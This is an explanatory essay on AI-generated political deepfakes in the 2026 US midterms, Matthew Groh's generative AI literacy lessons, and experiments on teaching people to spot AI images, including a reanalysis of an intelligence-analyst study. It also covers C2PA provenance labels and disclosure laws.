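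One of these ads shows a limit of quick rebuttals. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released a realistic AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The synthetic Talarico delivered remarks the real one had made, but the ad changed some wording and left out some context. Talarico couldn't simply issue a denial, as Zelensky had, because he had said much of what was in the video.

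Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, names him as one of the most deepfaked candidates. Javaid also describes heavy Republican losses. Those losses don't prove that the ads had no effect, since nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them, but Talarico's win shows that a candidate can win despite being deepfaked often. The results are weaker evidence about an anonymous fake released the night before a vote, because campaign ads run in public and give opponents time to respond.

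Voters couldn't rely on chatbots to check a suspicious clip. In 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots and found that most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. The chatbots handled false claims in text better and consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

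### "AI slop" and trust in pictures

In 2025, Groh predicted "AI slop" rather than a flood of photorealistic fakes, basing his forecast on what generators usually produced. The midterms a year later had both kinds of material. Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt benefited from cartoonish ads that worked more like memes, while Paxton's ad was realistic.

AI slop may even hurt the campaigns that use it. Kreps says voters on both the left and the right distrust AI, and she thinks Paxton might have done better to just present Talarico's own words.

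Even if Groh is right about slop, one good fake could still decide an election. Groh and his colleagues suggested that the political danger may come from "a single, highly polished, and extremely convincing video".

In 2026, Groh gave a more severe warning that trust in every visual medium ends once fakes become indistinguishable from real media. In Kellogg Insight, he applied this to business as well as news, since investors may rely on an entrepreneur's photographs of a product.

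The warning probably goes too far. In Groh's own speech experiments, people could barely tell real quotations from invented ones in a transcript, yet readers still believe many quotations in newspapers because they trust the newspaper. Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on familiar sources in the same way, and signed provenance records could help viewers check where a video came from.

Trusted sources can make mistakes too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, credited to seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. A researcher at Clemson University said that legitimate outlets had published some of this material. If trust depends on the source, unknown people will lose the most, such as a bystander who films a crime on a phone.

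## What does Groh want people to learn, and does teaching it work?

Groh wants people to know what AI generators can and cannot make, so that they can judge a picture by how hard it would be to fake as well as by its flaws. Short lessons about flaws help, but his probably helped less than he has reported. Researchers have mostly tested such lessons with quizzes, which poorly predict what people do online.

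### Generative AI literacy

Media literacy usually means checking who published something and why. At the National Academies workshop in April 2024, Groh said it would also have to include generative AI literacy, according to Frueh. In his slides, Groh asks viewers to consider how hard an image, video or recording would be to produce, and to look for flaws even when it seems real at first glance.

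The two belong together because a lack of flaws is stronger evidence in some pictures than in others. In 2024 a flawless business portrait was weak evidence of a real camera. A flawless snapshot of friends eating pizza was better evidence, since generators often got the fingers, the drinks and the grip on the slice wrong. This kind of knowledge goes out of date, so someone who learned in 2024 that group photographs are hard to fake may trust the wrong pictures once generators can make convincing ones.

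Groh thinks people learn these limits best by making things themselves. At the workshop he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," and argued that people who understand how misinformation is made can tell when someone is using it. He had already taught this way at the MIT Museum. For one assignment there, a retired software engineer asked ChatGPT to describe a company he had worked for. The answer included the false claim that the company had gone out of business while he was there. He caught the error because he knew the company, and he learned that a fluent answer can be false. But the Dana Center describes no before-and-after test, and many students still struggled to pick out fakes.

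Teaching people to make fakes could also backfire. On the workshop's online whiteboard, which the National Academies published, a participant cited the researcher danah boyd's example of young people who used media production skills to make slicker harmful videos and memes. Groh called this a good critique and acknowledged tradeoffs, but argued, without giving evidence, that training would do most people more good than harm. Still, the tools his students used were free and easy to find, so a course adds little to what a determined faker can already do.

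### Five kinds of flaw

In their 2024 guide, Kamali and colleagues sort the visible flaws in AI images into five kinds. They also show real photographs that look suspicious for innocent reasons.

| Kind of flaw | Example from an AI image | Real picture that could mislead a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Barack Obama's two hands merge into one | Joe Biden's eyes look black and hollow because the photograph has a low resolution |
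| Stylistic | Hair blows in the wind while everything else is still | Fashion photographs show perfect skin |
| Functional | A staircase has more steps on one side of a man than on the other | A marble staircase in Florence, built in 1574, has a confusing design |
| Physical | A man in short sleeves has a reflection in long sleeves | A security camera's fisheye lens bends the scene |
| Sociocultural | People wear bathing suits at a funeral | Timothy Treadwell, known as "Grizzly Man", really did pose with bears |

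Groh's slides apply this approach to the "Balenciaga Pope", a viral AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. He says it looks real at first glance, then points out three flaws. The physical flaw is that the shadow of the glasses doesn't match their rigid frame. The functional flaw is that the hand holds a water bottle in a way that suits neither a human grip nor the bottle's design. The ears also differ from those in a verified photograph of the Pope, which the guide classes as an anatomical flaw.

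The ear comparison works only for someone whose real photographs are easy to find. The other two checks need a reasonably sharp copy because, as the guide shows, reducing an image's resolution hides the details they rely on. The most obvious oddity, a pope in designer clothes, is weak evidence because public figures sometimes dress or behave unexpectedly.

Groh warned in the same slides that teaching people to look for the wrong flaws may make misinformation more misleading. A viewer taught to look for malformed hands may see normal ones and conclude that the picture is real. Another may mistake the grain of a compressed photograph for a sign of AI.

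This makes it a serious problem that generators change faster than lessons. Another participant raised that objection on the whiteboard, and Groh replied that not everyone needs to follow every advance, because an organisation could keep track and share materials with teachers. The guide shows how generators have improved at rendering the lettering on a Northwestern sweatshirt. A 2023 version of Stable Diffusion garbled it, a newer version left out only the "H", and the latest Midjourney model spelled the name correctly.

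Newer research supports his answer in part. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that newer models were not always harder to detect. Lessons improved accuracy in most conditions, and those about one generator's flaws usually helped more than general ones, so up-to-date teaching materials should be worth the effort. But someone looking at a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator made it. There are also many generators. *AIGI-26* (2026), a collection of images for testing detection software, covers 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026.

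Guo and colleagues also show how familiar advice for spotting AI images becomes outdated. They found malformed teeth in faces from all three older models, but in none of the 100 faces they examined from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or the 100 from GPT-5. Overly smooth skin appeared in more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces but in no more than a fifth of the GPT-5 faces. In August 2026, Kellogg Insight still listed waxy skin and missing teeth among the common signs of an AI image.

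### The lesson for intelligence analysts

Groh's best evidence that teaching works comes from an experiment in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). In it, 32 US intelligence analysts judged 40 images, took a 30-minute lesson from an expert, and judged 40 more. The lesson covered the five kinds of flaw using 50 AI images and seven real photographs. The real photographs had blemishes such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

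The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), from 72% to 82% after rounding. Kellogg Insight gives the starting figure as 73%. The paper attributes most of the gain to real photographs, on which it reports a rise of 14.2 points (interval 0.7 to 27.7). The reported 4-point gain on AI images could be due to chance. Groh told Kellogg Insight that recognising real images is "actually the hardest thing to do".

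These figures overstate the gain and probably misattribute it. The researchers split the images into two sets and randomly assigned each analyst to see one set before the lesson and the other after. According to the paper's regression results, the group that began with set A scored 72% on it, then 73% on set B, a gain of 1 percentage point. The other group scored 68% on set B, then 78% on set A, a gain of 10 points.

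The reported 9 points is the difference between those two gains, which is the wrong measure of the lesson's effect. It would be zero if the lesson had helped both groups equally and the sets were equally hard. The gains most likely differed because set A was easier. Averaging the two groups cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives a rise from 70% to about 75.5%, and neither group reached 82%.

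The same averaging changes which images account for the improvement:

- Accuracy on AI images rose by about 8 points, from 77.5% to 85.5%.
- Accuracy on real photographs rose by about 3 points, from 64% to 67%.

Other results in the paper are consistent with this. It reports gains of 9.2 points for analysts with no experience of digital forensics, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more than a year, which average 5.5. In a separate analysis that does combine both groups, analysts became clearly better at telling real from fake. They also shifted slightly towards calling images AI-generated, though the shift was too small to rule out chance. If most of the gain had come from real photographs, they should have shifted towards calling images real. The claim that the lesson mainly reduced false positives is therefore doubtful, and so is the paper's 40-point gain on portraits,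 which rests on the same calculation.

The lesson still seems to have worked without making analysts more suspicious of real photographs. Kamali and colleagues cite several earlier courses that improved people's accuracy on fakes but worsened it on real images. At the workshop, Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher, had asked how to teach about disinformation without making people cynical.

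The analysts' comments changed too. Before the lesson they wrote things like "fingers" or "something looks off", and afterwards some named specific problems, such as doors that opened onto empty space. They wrote fewer than half as many comments the second time, though, so the change is only suggestive.

No group took the second test without a lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain, though probably only a little. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), people averaged 54% on deliberately difficult pictures and improved only slightly over repeated attempts. But participants in Groh's 2025 image study improved as they became used to the quiz.

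The researchers tested the analysts immediately after the lesson but not later, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The lesson and the test also used images from the 2024 versions of the same three generators. An analyst who learned to spot the flaws in those images might do no better on images from 2026.

### Which lessons work, and for how long?

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) report a larger trial that compared five lessons with no lesson. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed results from 1,112. One group read hints based on the same five kinds of flaw, a second saw the hints with example pictures, and a third hunted for flaws in a timed game. A fourth practised on ten images and learned after each whether they were right, and a fifth read a paragraph about how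 image generators work. Everyone, including the group that received no lesson, then judged ten AI images and five real ones.

| Lesson | AI images identified | Real images identified | AI images identified two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written hints | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| Hints with pictures | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
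| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% |

Only the written hints and the hints with pictures clearly improved people's accuracy on AI images. The hints with pictures raised accuracy by 13 points and Groh's half-hour lesson seems to have raised it by 8, but the people and images differed too much for a fair comparison. Both experiments suggest that people learn to spot flaws best by seeing them.

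Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical tests were inconclusive. Accuracy on real images was 4 points lower in the group that saw pictures, and the data fit anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about 9 points. Where fakes are rare, even a 4-point loss on real images would cause more mistakes than a 13-point gain on fakes would prevent. A second sample of 561 people showed almost no difference on real images. None of the example pictures in this lesson were real photographs, whereas Groh's lesson included seven. Seeing real photographs may have kept the analysts from doubting real images, but neither experiment tested this.

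It is also unclear how long the benefits of such lessons last. After two weeks, the advantage from seeing pictures had shrunk to 5 points in one sample, which could have been due to chance, but was still almost 9 points and statistically significant in the second. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months and found no significant decline in accuracy. These results suggest that some of the benefit can last, at least when the test images come from generators the lesson covered.

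The paragraph about how generators work did not reliably help, which counts against the simplest reading of Groh's argument from Feynman. But it was a weak test of his proposal. The paragraph explained that AI learns patterns from millions of pictures and called the possibilities "endless", without mentioning what generators do badly, and participants didn't make anything themselves.

Groh told Kellogg Insight in 2026 that he still recommends "playing around with these tools". The analysts' scores are only weak evidence that this helps. Before the lesson, those who rarely used generative AI scored 68% and frequent users scored 72%, but each group had only about ten people. A proper test would have one group spend half an hour making images while another studied examples of flaws.

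### From the quiz to the news feed

Sam Wineburg of Stanford, who commented on Groh's panel at the workshop, asked whether the proposed lessons matched what students do online. The experiments are a poor match for that behavior. The analysts saw one image at a time and spent an average of 27 seconds on each, whereas people online see a picture among many others, usually with a caption and an account name. Geissler and colleagues cite research in which only 2% of participants used a systematic strategy unprompted, such as carefully zooming in. The test is more realistic for intelligence analysts, because judging evidence is their job.

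The last pages of the 2024 guide give advice that fits ordinary browsing better, recommending searching for earlier copies of an image, reading reputable news coverage and consulting fact-checking sites. Neither the analyst study nor the trial of five lessons measured whether people do these things. Kamali and colleagues also cite a study in which searching online for misinformation could make it seem more believable.

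Geissler and colleagues did ask people whether they would share each image. In the first sample, hints with pictures reduced willingness to share images that people had recognised as AI-generated, from 15% to 6%. The second sample showed no such effect. The evidence that lessons improve quiz scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change what people post.

### Labels and disclosure rules

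Joshua Braun of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who studies the advertising money behind disinformation, made a broader objection at the workshop. He compared relying on media literacy with telling people to drive more carefully without making cars and roads safer. The analyst study supports him, because even after a lesson from an expert, people whose work involves judging evidence got about a quarter of the images wrong.

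In his slides, Groh describes generative AI literacy as a complement to other protective measures. He also wants disclosure rules, though he told Kellogg Insight that such "policymaking isn't here yet". One reason it is difficult in the United States is that the First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech, as Jeff Kosseff, a law professor at the US Naval Academy, told the workshop. Kosseff said he would rather see the government pay for media literacy and libraries.

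Provenance labels avoid some of that difficulty because they don't require anyone to rule on what is true. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has developed a standard for them. Groh described the labels to his museum class as a kind of digital serial number or signature that companies attach to a file. They let viewers see where an image or video came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. He also raised the concern that the public may not adopt them. As the Dana Center puts it, the labels are "essentially useless" if people don't know about them and look for them.

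Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who has worked on the technology, agreed at the workshop that researchers needed to find out whether consumers would use the labels. According to the National Academies, he also said that large technology companies had announced a few weeks earlier that they would adopt Content Credentials, a C2PA standard that puts an icon on files that carry signed information.

Labels can also disappear. The 2024 guide notes that taking a screenshot can erase a file's metadata, the information stored alongside the image. A missing label is therefore weak evidence of whether a picture is real. A valid signature is more useful, because it can support an authentic recording when someone calls it fake. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article about disinformation in Ukraine, writes that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but its role is shifting towards proving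 that real footage is real.

Platforms have gone further since Groh taught his course. In July 2026, TikTok announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee and would add an AI literacy hub to its app, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The hub could be the kind of shared, up-to-date resource Groh had in mind, and it would reach people where they see fakes. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram expanded its enforcement of AI labels in December and put more of the responsibility on creators.

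Groh's remark that disclosure rules had not arrived is also out of date in some places. Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026) reports that by November 2026, labels were mandatory for some advertisements in the European Union, India, China and New York. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* also reports a new disclosure law in California and state laws on election deepfakes. Legal coverage remains patchy, and most AI campaign videos in the 2026 midterms carried no disclosure. Such rules also work best on identifiable advertisers, because someone who makes an anonymous fake to deceive voters has no reason to label it.

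Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Vít's Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes social networks putting "Made with AI" on ordinary camera photos. If that happens often, people will have good reason to ignore the labels even when they understand them.
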